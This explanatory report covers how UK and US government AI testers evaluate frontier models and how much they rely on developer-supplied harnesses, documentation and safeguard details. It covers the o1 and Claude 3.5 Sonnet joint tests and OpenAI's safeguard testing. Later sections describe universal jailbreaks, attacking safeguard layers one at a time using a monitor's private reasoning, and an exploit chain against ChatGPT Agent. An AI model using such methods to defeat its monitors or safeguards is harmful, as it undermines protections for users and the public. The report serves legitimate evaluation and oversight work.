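# How government AI testers depend on developers' harnesses, prompts and documentation

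## What government testers build themselves and what developers supply

Several governments now test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, to learn whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether the developer's protections would stop that person. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a US center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, do most of the testing considered here. The US center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of the period. Both bodies often receive a model before the public does.

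A language model takes in text and puts out text, so a tester has to wrap software around it before it can, say, attack a server. This software, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many sources), consists of the prompts, tools, control loop, memory and retries that let the model act as an agent. The same model can score quite differently with a different harness. Developers usually know their models best, and they may give the tester all or part of a harness, or advice on building one, along with statements about the model that the tester cannot always check. The finding then rests partly on the developer's work, and how much that matters depends on the purpose of the test.

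### The testers and their agreements

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on February 14, 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 essay by its staff, argued that a government tester can choose which risks to examine and check a company's claims without a conflict of interest. It also argued that the science was too young for a test to certify a system as safe. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It writes its tests in Inspect, its own open-source framework.

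The US center began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is now also the title of NIST's page on the center. The new name follows an executive order in which President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across US agencies. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA hurried to comply. NIST's general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term by September 30, 2026, and news agencies were using the new acronym by October 12. Most of the center's published model assessments predate the change and carry the name CAISI.

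Developers give the center their models under agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover testing before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, some of them on unreleased models. In late June, Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, called Meta the last holdout among major US developers. Meta's reply is the title of Hale (2026), *We hope to sign the agreement soon*.

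Most of this is voluntary. NIST calls the center's agreements voluntary, and UK AISI says it works "with companies" on tests before release. On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered officials to design a second voluntary US scheme, under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a model that has advanced cyber abilities before trusted partners get it. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause that denies any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but access still depends mostly on developers' consent.

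A company can therefore decline without breaking a US law, but it is still under pressure to agree. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the administration had put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model and had told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Such pressure probably gets a tester access to a model. It is less clear that it gets the tester a good harness, a candid account of the filters or enough time, and a tester that works by consent has to ask for each of those.

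The developer's permission matters only for closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) are public, and CAISI has assessed several such Chinese models.

### How an agent test runs

Much cybersecurity testing uses "capture the flag" tasks. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, somewhere on a target computer, and the model has to break in and find it.

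1. The tester starts an isolated computer that holds the target and the flag, and fixes a token budget: the amount of text the model may process and produce on this attempt. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
2. The harness sends the model its first prompt. This holds the system prompt, meaning standing instructions that come before any task, then the task itself, then a list of the tools available, such as a command line.
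3. The model answers with text. Usually it reasons a little and ends with a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run some command.
4. The harness runs the command on the isolated computer and sends back whatever came out, including error messages.
5. The model reads the result and makes its next request. The cycle goes on until the model submits a flag or the budget runs out.
6. A script compares the submitted string with the real flag and records success or failure.

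The tester repeats this because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. UK AISI ran each task ten times per model for its trends report, unless it stated otherwise. Tasks without a flag need another kind of score. For example, the institute has a second language model grade answers to open-ended biology questions against a rubric written by human experts, and it calibrates that grader against experts' scores.

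A harness that does only what steps 2 to 5 describe is a ReAct loop, the simplest common design, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Better harnesses add to this loop, and small choices in those additions can determine whether an attempt succeeds. For example, if a scan of the target prints 5,000 lines and the harness passes on only the first 200, the model never sees a useful line at number 3,000, and the attempt counts as the model's failure.

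Long attempts also cause problems because, in the simplest version of the loop, the harness sends the whole record of the attempt back to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, turn 100 involves 200,000 tokens, and the hundred turns total about 10 million. Long attempts therefore use up the budget quickly, and eventually the record exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness, or the model when the harness instructs it to, condenses the record to keep what the model needs. If the condensed version omits a password that the model found at turn 12, the model may spend turns 80 to 95 finding it again.

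### What a developer may supply

Testers could in principle build everything except the model. In practice developers offer a good deal more, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sorted the possibilities by how much each reveals. The items that recur are these:

- The model endpoint, which is the address where the tester's software sends text and gets replies, and its settings: how random the output is, how long the model may reason, how many requests per minute it accepts. The developer also decides which version of the model answers there. NIST says that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Without one, a refusal looks the same in the score as an inability.
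- A system prompt. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester who can read it may discover that a failure came from a safety instruction and had nothing to do with skill.
- A harness, either as working software or as a description of one. Charnock and colleagues put the architecture of the harness in their most generous category of disclosure, since it can expose trade secrets.
- Tools, such as a particular file editor or browser. A model may have had much of its training with one format of tool call and do worse with another.
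- Elicitation guidance. Elicitation is the work of drawing out the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, harness and budget, and the developer has usually been doing it for months before the tester starts.
- Results of its own tests. These range from a yes-or-no statement that nothing inside the company contradicts the tester's finding up to full reports with transcripts.
- Descriptions of its safeguards: the refusal training, filters, monitors and account bans meant to stop misuse. A short description names them. A fuller one gives the thresholds at which a filter acts, and the fullest kind of access lets the tester query the filter directly.

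Testers also depend on developers for time. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The institute had sorted its tests into tiers in a 2024 essay. Light automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The deepest work, with expert attackers and human studies, took several weeks. In a week, the institute could do the light tests and perhaps some of the middle tier.

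Whether a tester can check an item from the developer matters more than the item's length or secrecy. A tester can run a harness and see what score comes out, or try a piece of guidance and drop it if it does nothing. But a tester can only believe or set aside a sentence such as "our internal tests found no higher score". A developer assertion is a statement about the model that a tester receives from the developer and relies on without being able to check. Even using the endpoint involves relying on one, since a tester who only sends text and reads replies cannot see which weights are behind the address, or whether customers will get the same ones.

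Evaluators call that arrangement black-box access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish it from grey-box access, where the tester also sees some of the numbers inside the model or can train it further, and from white-box access, where the tester sees all of them. More access lets the tester check some of the developer's claims. It also raises the chance that someone leaks or reconstructs the model, which is the main reason companies limit access.

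### Why a capability score is a lower bound

In a hypothetical example, a tester has 100 cyber tasks, and the government has decided that a model that solves at least 50 of them is a serious concern. The model being tested solves 40 with the tester's simple harness and 55 with the developer's.

Has the model crossed the threshold? It has, and the 40 does not count against the 55. When a model solves a task under fair conditions, it has shown that it can. When it fails, the cause may be the model, or it may be the truncated output, the small budget or the clumsy prompt. So one score shows only that the model can do at least that much. In symbols, with *s*(*h*) for the score under setup *h*:

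capability = the maximum of *s*(*h*) over all setups *h* that a realistic user could afford

A tester's score cannot exceed that maximum if a realistic user could also afford the tester's setup. A tester with only the simple harness would have reported 40, ten below the threshold, which might have reassured a reader. Reporting a result below what the model could do with a better setup is called under-elicitation.

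Running the developer's harness as well as the tester's own can only raise the maximum score or leave it unchanged. The 55 is still valid even though the developer wrote the harness, provided the tester ran the harness itself on its own tasks and did its own scoring. Using the developer's harness instead of the tester's own can lower the reported score. If the developer's harness had solved only 30, a tester who ran nothing else would have reported 30, when its own simple loop would have solved 40. A company that wants a low score has an interest in that arrangement, but the score could also be low without any such intent, since a harness tuned for customers' office work may be poor at cyberattacks.

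The performance gap between harnesses can be large. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks, UK AISI compared each period's best model in a simple ReAct loop with the best model in the best external harness. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better harness increased the average success rate by almost 40%. The institute says that, historically, a new generation's strongest model in the simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agent. Its latest tests showed the gap narrowing, but it could not tell whether harnesses had come to matter less or the benchmark was running out of hard tasks. I expect the 40% figure somewhat overstates the benefit of harnesses, because SWE-bench is public and developers can tune harnesses to it.

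 The 40% may flatter harnesses somewhat, because SWE-bench is public and people who build harnesses can tune them to it.

The UK AI Security Institute warned in 2024 that elicitation overestimates ability when the tester tunes the setup on the same tasks it then reports results on. Chance alone can produce this effect. A model that solves each task with probability one half will solve 55 or more out of 100 about 18% of the time, so the 55 in the example is weaker evidence than it looks. If the tester tries ten harnesses, each with a true rate of 50%, and reports the best score, that score will average around 58 when the runs are independent. The standard remedy in machine learning is to tune on one set of tasks and report on another. A success that comes from a mistake in the test should not count either, since finding the flag that way doesn't show that the model can break into anything.

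The phrase "a realistic user could afford" excludes setups that cost more than any plausible attacker would pay. Setting that limit takes judgment about attackers, which no benchmark provides. Outsiders also publish better harnesses after a model's release, so its capability in this sense can rise while its weights stay the same. UK AISI gave new agent frameworks as one reason to test a model again after release.

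### Why inside help complicates a safeguard test

A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Testers usually measure this by effort, often the hours skilled people need to find a jailbreak, an input that gets past the protections. The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in that effort between two models released six months apart, and it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

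Here the tester is trying to estimate the least effort a realistic outsider would need to get through. If the tester uses only what an outsider has, the effort behind any successful attack is an upper limit on that minimum. But if the developer has described its filter, the tester might use the description to break through in 10 hours. The flaw is real and the developer should fix it, but the attack may depend on something no outsider knows. In that case, the 10 hours are weak evidence of how long a criminal would need. A criminal might need 500 hours, or might never succeed.

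If a team that has read the filter's description cannot break it in 100 hours, that is better evidence of the filter's strength than the same failure by a team that knew nothing about it.

Strictly, the same rule applies to capability tests, so a setup counts if a realistic user could have it. A harness that only the company had and nobody else could match would make the 55 as hard to interpret as the 10 hours. In practice, outsiders can often buy, copy or reinvent a harness, while developers deliberately keep their filter thresholds secret. This is a difference of degree, because secrets do leak. A week of testing with inside information may also be a fair stand-in for a year of attempts by outsiders without it, but the test cannot confirm this guess.

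### Four questions for every case

The cases from 2024 to 2026 vary a lot in how testers and developers divided the work. The four questions used here to compare them were written for this report and don't come from a testing standard.

It matters who chose the claim that a test is supposed to support or refute, for example that a model gives a novice no real help with a pathogen. A tester can do careful work on a claim that the developer picked because it was easy to meet. It also matters who chose the tasks, since a developer can train on tasks it has seen. UK AISI keeps some of its own tasks private, including two sets of over 280 open-ended questions each in chemistry and biology.

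One question about any test is who chose the setup, which includes the harness, prompts, tools, budget, time and model version. For a capability test, the key detail is whether the tester used the developer's setup in addition to its own or in place of it. For a safeguard test, it is whether the tester knew things that an outsider would not.

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators receive limited information and often cannot verify it. A finding can still hold if its conclusion does not depend on the unverified statements, but if it needs one of them to be true, the finding is no more independent than the source of that statement.

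The developer, the tester or the government above the tester may decide whether a result is published, when, and in how much detail. UK AISI has a good reason to withhold the details of its high-risk tasks, since publishing them could help attackers. Its trends report pools results and does not compare particular developers, so readers cannot use it to check a company's claims about a particular model.

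*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found in November 2026 that the US center, CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP they feared that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had reported in October on a plan to move three senior officials there. The White House had also finalized its voluntary testing framework in August, but the text was still not public on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing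 AI models remains hidden*.

The center still publishes some work that doesn't require a US developer's consent. NIST's news list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August 2026 with public weights, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, open for comment until February 2027.

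## The joint US and UK test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024

The fullest public account of government testers building their own harnesses is *Joint Pre-Deployment Test: OpenAI o1*, published on December 18, 2024, by the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), as both were then called. OpenAI had given the institutes early access to o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and released it on December 5. The paper (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes the institutes' harness down to its timeouts and reports the trouble they had getting o1 to work in it. Those problems are still instructive, although o1 is long obsolete.

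The institutes ran separate tests and helped each other with methods and interpretation. US AISI used public benchmarks in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning. UK AISI used a mostly private set of cyber challenges plus tasks in software engineering and general reasoning, and did not publish its biology findings. Both compared o1 with four models already on the market: its predecessor o1-preview, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the June and October 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the cyber tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

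### The harness and the five steps

Both institutes used a plain ReAct loop and ran o1's commands on an isolated Linux machine. The tools varied by subject:

- a bash shell for typing commands into the machine
- a Python interpreter
- tools for creating and editing files, including an editor modeled on a published coding harness called SWE-agent
- Ghidra, a National Security Agency program that turns compiled software back into something a person can read (cyber tasks only)
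- a tool for submitting an answer, which ended the attempt on most tasks

In the US cyber tests, o1 had ten attempts at each challenge. An attempt failed if the model had not submitted the flag after 100 messages, each with one tool call. Shell commands timed out after 180 seconds. A malformed tool call presumably used up a message, so a model that often got the format wrong could make fewer valid tool calls.

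Some of the elicitation was built into the harness. On the machine learning tasks, the submission tool returned an error until the model had used at least 25 messages or 30 minutes of tool time, which stopped it from submitting its first idea. By contrast, UK AISI deliberately kept its cyber prompts minimal, often giving the model little more than the address where the flag was hidden.

The work went in five steps:

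1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a development set, a group of tasks reserved for tuning, and read the results for anything that might be holding the model back.
2. They changed prompts and task environments to fix what they found.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. Problems remained, so they went back to the development set and worked on making the bugs rarer.
5. They reran the full set, reviewed the results and wrote the report.

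Step 4 carries some risk of inflating the score, because the staff had already seen the full results when they made the second round of repairs. They limited this risk by making those repairs on the development set. They were also trying to fix bugs, which is much less likely to inflate a score than tuning prompts toward particular solutions.

### What went wrong with o1

The version of o1 that the institutes received had faults in tool calling and output formatting. If a model's request isn't in a form that the software can turn into a command, nothing happens on the target machine, however good the idea behind the request. Both institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for the harness to recover from errors. They published only scores obtained with these changes, so readers can't tell how many points the changes added.

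The institutes also wrote that a version of o1 "better optimized for tool use might exhibit better performance on many evaluations", and they made no claims about other versions. This is a large caveat because the test was meant to inform people about a model about to be released to the public.

UK AISI's software agent was probably tuned less than the cyber agents. The institute says it ran its development tasks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, fixed egregious errors that stopped tasks from functioning, and did not otherwise adjust the design to raise scores. If that description is complete, o1 took the software tests in a harness that staff had debugged on a competitor's model and an older OpenAI model, but not on o1 itself.

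### The scores

| Test | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved within ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| Cybench, average single attempt | 35% | 30% |
| UK cyber tasks, "technical non-expert" tier, within ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber tasks, "cybersecurity apprentice" tier, within ten attempts | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| UK software engineering, single attempt | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning, single attempt | 57% | 58% |
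| US machine learning tasks, average attempt | 48% | 49% |
| US machine learning tasks, best of ten attempts | 81% | 78% |

Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges that Stanford researchers assembled from professional competitions. o1 solved 18 of them (45%), including every challenge that any reference model solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. The fastest human team had taken 42 minutes to solve one of those three, Permuted, which o1 solved in all ten attempts.

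The report by US AISI and UK AISI gives two figures for o1 on the apprentice tier. The summary of the cyber chapter gives 46%, level with Claude, while the detailed UK results give 36%, which NIST repeated on its website. The detailed results put the tier at 13 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%, since five would be 38% and six would be 46%. The report also gives 36% for o1 on apprentice-level vulnerability discovery alone, so someone may have copied the wrong number. The disagreement amounts to about one task, but it determines whether o1 tied with Claude or trailed it.

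Small task counts also affect other results in the table. UK AISI's easiest tier had 29 tasks in its previous test. If it had the same number in the o1 test, the gap between 79% and 90% is three tasks. UK AISI put o1 within the margin of error of the best models.

The institutes calculated that margin as the standard error of the mean across tasks, which on Cybench is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about 8 percentage points. It estimates how much the score might change if the testers drew another 40 challenges of the same kind. As the institutes note, it leaves out the effect of agent design, so it does not cover how the score might change if they ran the same 40 challenges with a different harness. For o1, agent design was probably the larger source of uncertainty.

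UK AISI went further and declined to assess the ceiling of o1's capabilities. It had tried one type of agent architecture, had not tailored it to o1 for particular tasks, and had run out of time for more elicitation. Both institutes also spent far less per task than it would have cost to hire a human, which is another reason to read the scores as lower bounds.

The 100-message limit may also have lowered o1's score. US AISI noticed that o1 kept solving challenges near the limit, after the other models had mostly stopped.

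So the 45% is good evidence that o1 could solve at least 18 of those challenges. The comparisons with other models are much weaker evidence. NIST concluded that o1 performed largely "on par with the reference models tested", apart from cryptography, but that conclusion depends on every model having a harness that suits it about equally well.

### Where the faults lay

A tool call may fail because the model hasn't learned to write calls reliably, because the harness parses them too strictly or describes the tools badly, or because the two use different formats, even if each works well on its own. Each cause needs a different fix, and the published results contain some clues about which one was responsible.

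Bugged Tools is a UK AISI task family in which the model has to use tools that may be faulty, notice when they are, and still give a correct answer. On single attempts o1 succeeded 24% of the time, against 73% for o1-preview and 72% for the October Claude. o1 may have trusted tool output too much, which would be a weakness of the model, or the software may have misread the format of its tool calls, so that it never reached the part of the task that tests whether it notices faults. Reading the transcripts would probably show which, but UK AISI did not inspect all of them by hand for tasks of this length. The family accounts for only part of o1's deficit. It appears to count toward the software engineering average, and without it that average is about 54% for o1 and about 66% for Claude.

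Another clue is that o1's ranking changed with the number of attempts. On UK AISI's shorter tasks, o1 averaged 55% with one attempt, behind o1-preview at 60% and Claude at 58%. With several attempts, o1 led with 84%, ahead of o1-preview at 80% and Claude at 81%. The US machine learning tasks show the same reversal.

An intermittent fault would produce this pattern. Suppose a model solves some task 60% of the time when nothing breaks, and a formatting fault ruins a third of its attempts at random. Its single-attempt rate drops to 40%, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is still 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. The evidence is thin, since these gaps are small next to the error bars and an erratic model would produce much the same pattern. But it suggests that faults lowered o1's single-attempt scores more than its ten-attempt scores, and the UK's headline software and reasoning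 results use single attempts.

The third piece of evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models and tested an earlier version of o1. OpenAI (2024) summarized METR's findings in the *o1 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the release. With METR's simple harness, o1 seemed to do worse than a public model. METR then adapted the harness, partly by having it choose among six options at each step, and o1 overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet and matched people who had two hours per task. Claude was still running in the simple harness, so that comparison favors o1. Even after the changes, METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, many of them caused by failing to use the tools correctly. METR had no information about the tool-use formats OpenAI had used to train the model.

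OpenAI's own testers also got poor results from o1. On OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, with twelve attempts each and up to 60 rounds of tool use, o1 solved 13% at both the professional and college levels, while o1-preview had solved 16% and 25%. On Cybench, US AISI found that o1 did better than o1-preview. OpenAI attributed o1's lower scores on its own challenges largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, which suggests the main cause lay in the model. But OpenAI ran some of its autonomy tests in a simple harness it had written for o1-preview and o1-mini, so it faced a version of the government testers' problem.

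It was also unclear which version of o1 each party had tested. OpenAI described the version in its own risk tests as near-final. But *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Roon, the online name of an OpenAI employee, as saying that the company ran those tests on an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through development) that followed instructions less well. The government institutes say they tested a version released on December 5, though they also call it an early version without the full set of protections planned for the public.

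On December 17, the day before the institutes published, OpenAI (2024) announced in *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* a newly trained version of o1 for software developers. It supported function calling, a built-in interface for tool calls, and OpenAI reported that it beat GPT-4o by a wide margin in its function-calling tests. So people who built agents on this o1 were using a model that the institutes had not tested and that had improved where the tested version was weak.

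The institutes wrote that every model they tested offered a function-calling interface and that they used it to specify the output format. But SiliconANGLE reported at the time that the public version of o1-preview, one of the reference models, did not support function calling. OpenAI may have given the institutes a private endpoint that did, or the institutes may have imitated the interface in the prompt. They don't specify which in their description of the method. A model would probably do worse with an imitation than with a format it had learned in training.

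Documentation from OpenAI could have settled some of this. Nothing in the institutes' account of their method mentions a description of the tool-call format, so it is unclear whether they had one. Two or three pages would have been enough to say:

- what format o1 had learned for tool calls, with examples
- whether this checkpoint had finished its training in function calling, and which known faults OpenAI expected to fix before release
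- what OpenAI itself scored on a few shared tasks, with the harness it used

The first item is the most valuable and the easiest to trust, because a tester can try the format and see whether the errors stop. The second would have been a claim by the developer that the testers could not check, though it would have helped them word the caveat. With the third, the testers could have run the same tasks and found out whether their harness was lowering the model's scores. None of the three would have fixed a checkpoint that followed instructions badly. To get past that problem, the institutes needed the later model or permission to test again after release.

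### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet test a month earlier

The institutes had already run a joint test on the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published on November 19, 2024 as *Joint Pre-Deployment Test: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They used the same loop as for o1 and much the same tools, but needed only four steps. They tuned on the development set, made repairs, ran everything and reviewed, correcting a few bugs at the end. They described their agents as "particularly optimized" for Claude, which is a reasonable choice when testing whether a new model might be dangerous, since it errs toward a high score for that model. They had the same aim for o1, but much of the effort went into making the tool calls work.

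The faults the testers found when running Claude were clearly in the harness. A change in UK AISI's testing infrastructure had made the Python tool time out. The target machine's name was stored in a system variable when it should have been in the prompt. In some attempts, Claude found the flag but submitted it in the wrong form because the prompt was ambiguous, and staff counted those as successes by hand. Fixing the Python tool and the machine name raised the scores.

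UK AISI also had a way in that test to tell a weak model from a weak setup. After Claude failed a task on its own, an expert gave it hints or stepped in mid-attempt to see how much help it needed. In one task, Claude kept finding two of three vulnerabilities but showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic one, even with extra hints. In another, it failed to write a working exploit even after UK AISI gave it the right strategy and skeleton code. Those failures look like limits of the model. Such probing would have been especially useful in the o1 test, but the o1 report contains none for cyber tasks, and UK AISI listed manual probing among the things it would have done with more time.

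The o1 report used the October version of Claude as a reference model, so the two reports also allow an unplanned comparison between two measurements of the same released model, made about a month apart.

| Test of the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet | November report | December report |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, within ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK apprentice tier, within ten attempts | 36% | 46% |
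| US machine learning tasks, average attempt | 57% | 49% |

Some of the change in Claude's scores is chance, and some comes from changes to the tests. The apprentice tier went from 14 tasks to 13, and US AISI raised the limit on the machine learning tasks from 60 messages to 100. Claude's scores moved by as much as ten points with no change to the model, which is as large as o1's lead on Cybench.

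The November test also covered safeguards, which the o1 test left out. UK AISI had written an attack prompt for the June version of Claude, using a publicly known strategy, and reused it unchanged on the new version. On questions from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the new model complied 78% of the time on one attempt and 98% of the time within five. The attack barely affected its accuracy on hard science questions, so the model was still competent when it complied. The testers' independence is easy to judge here because they needed no secrets from Anthropic. An outsider with some skill could have done the same, so the result is good evidence of how little effort an attack took.

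Testers have since changed parts of this method. The fixed message cap has held up least well. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), UK AISI found that raising the caps on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability and how fast the frontier seems to advance. The institute's 2026 cyber tests with its own simple agent use larger token budgets. Relying on a single in-house harness has also become harder to defend, and OpenAI has asked testers to run its Codex harness. Testers still use the ReAct loop.

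## Testing OpenAI's safeguards with the company's inside information, 2025 and 2026

In the o1 test, the institutes may have scored the model too low because they knew too little about it. In the tests of OpenAI's safeguards that began in May 2025, OpenAI told UK AISI so much about its defenses that a successful attack by the institute is weaker evidence of what a criminal could do.

The work covered two releases. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched on July 17, 2025, could browse the web and run code for its user, and GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it took precautions as if it could. As OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains, someone who wanted forbidden help had to get past several layers:

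1. OpenAI trained the model to refuse any request for help with weapons and to give only general answers on other risky biology.
2. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation concerned biology and, if so, passed it on.
3. A second model, the monitor, reasoned about the text and blocked it if it fell into a forbidden category. On a deliberately hard test set, it caught about 84% of what it should have caught.
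4. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for suspicious accounts and banned them.

The testers were mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across many harmful requests. OpenAI expected that anyone building a biological weapon would need the model's help for weeks or months, so it was much less concerned about one lucky answer than about a method that worked reliably.

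### What UK AISI received

Most of what the public knows about the arrangement comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a post of September 12, 2025. OpenAI gave the institute:

- prototypes of the safeguards that the public could not use
- versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only"
- its internal policy guidance on what counts as biological misuse
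- the monitor's chain of thought, meaning the written reasoning behind its decision to pass or block a message
- custom configurations, including some with particular protections switched off so that the team could attack one layer at a time
- accounts that OpenAI would not ban

Attacking one layer at a time can greatly reduce the number of attempts a tester needs. Suppose, hypothetically, that two layers each let through one attempt in 50, independently of each other. An outsider who faces both gets through about once in 2,500 attempts, and almost all the failures look the same. A tester who can switch off either layer gets through the other about once in 50 attempts and learns something each time. Seeing the monitor's reasoning also helps, because the tester can tell how close a failed attempt came.

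Some jailbreaks get a model to answer but make it much less competent. A tester can compare the jailbroken model's answer with the unguarded model's to see whether the attack produced anything useful.

UK AISI confirmed this account in general terms in a short statement dated September 13, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. It mentions "non-public tooling and safeguard details" from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and refers readers to the companies' own posts for the rest. AISI says the work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

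### Attack, repair and attack again

UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked the new version. The teams met about once a week from May until GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI's engineers joined some of the meetings and built new test configurations in response to the institute's findings.

UK AISI ran the first rounds on o3, an earlier OpenAI model, with an older set of protections. By the launch of ChatGPT Agent in July, it had completed four rounds and found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI said it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with the institute for more testing. By September, the total had risen to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, probably because it also includes GPT-5 and faults short of a universal attack, such as errors in how OpenAI had configured the product.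 OpenAI's fixes included changes to the product's engineering, corrections to how it enforced its policy, and more training for the classifiers.

The institute found several jailbreaks that bypassed GPT-5's refusal training without making the model less capable. One got past every layer of safeguards, while the monitor flagged the output of the others. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it was still patching the one that got through.

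FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5 through OpenAI's ordinary developer interface. It found several partial weaknesses and one possible route past the monitor that badly degraded the output. Unlike UK AISI, it did not find an attack that beat every layer and still gave good answers. The comparison isn't controlled, because UK AISI also had about three months and, by August, a team that knew the system well. Still, the difference in results is what one would expect if inside access matters a lot.

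OpenAI improved its monitoring by training and measuring it against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. This is a sensible way to fix a monitor, but once OpenAI has tuned the monitor on those attacks, blocking them no longer gives much evidence about how it would handle attacks that nobody has tried yet. Getting that evidence requires a fresh round of attacks.

OpenAI has since begun routinely checking old attacks. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company tests GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and has also run new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement against kinds of attack OpenAI already knew about, but it is harder to judge how well it carries over to new ones.

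### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's main published work on the agent tested whether an outsider could turn it against an innocent user, whereas UK AISI tested whether a malicious user could get forbidden help from the model.

CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then found two new security vulnerabilities in the released product. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first judged the flaws useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. After more analysis, it found a way past those protections, and the full chain of exploits worked about half the time.

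A 50% success rate is worse for the defender than it may sound, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

OpenAI says that CAISI reported the attacks immediately and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It does not say whether CAISI tried the attack again afterward, so the only evidence that the fix worked is OpenAI's own claim. CAISI's discovery of the flaws depended much less on OpenAI's help. CAISI successfully attacked the product that customers were using, and a patient customer could have learned after launch most of what CAISI learned from early access. Early access saved CAISI time, whereas UK AISI was reading a monitor's private reasoning, which customers never see.

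### GPT-5.5 and the fix that UK AISI could not check

By April 2026, the concern had widened to include hacking as well as biology. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public that month and rated its cyber capability "High" under its own risk framework, one level below "Critical". The cyber safeguards were much like those for biology, with refusal training, a topic classifier, a reasoning monitor and action against accounts. Vetted security professionals could apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

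UK AISI tested these cyber safeguards before launch, alongside capability tests run with its own simple agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute found a universal jailbreak that took six hours of expert work to develop. It drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including when the model was working as an agent over many turns.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. UK AISI could not verify that the final setup worked because the version it received for testing had a configuration fault. OpenAI released the model and disclosed the problem in the system card, but did not explain there why it had not supplied a corrected version and waited for the result.

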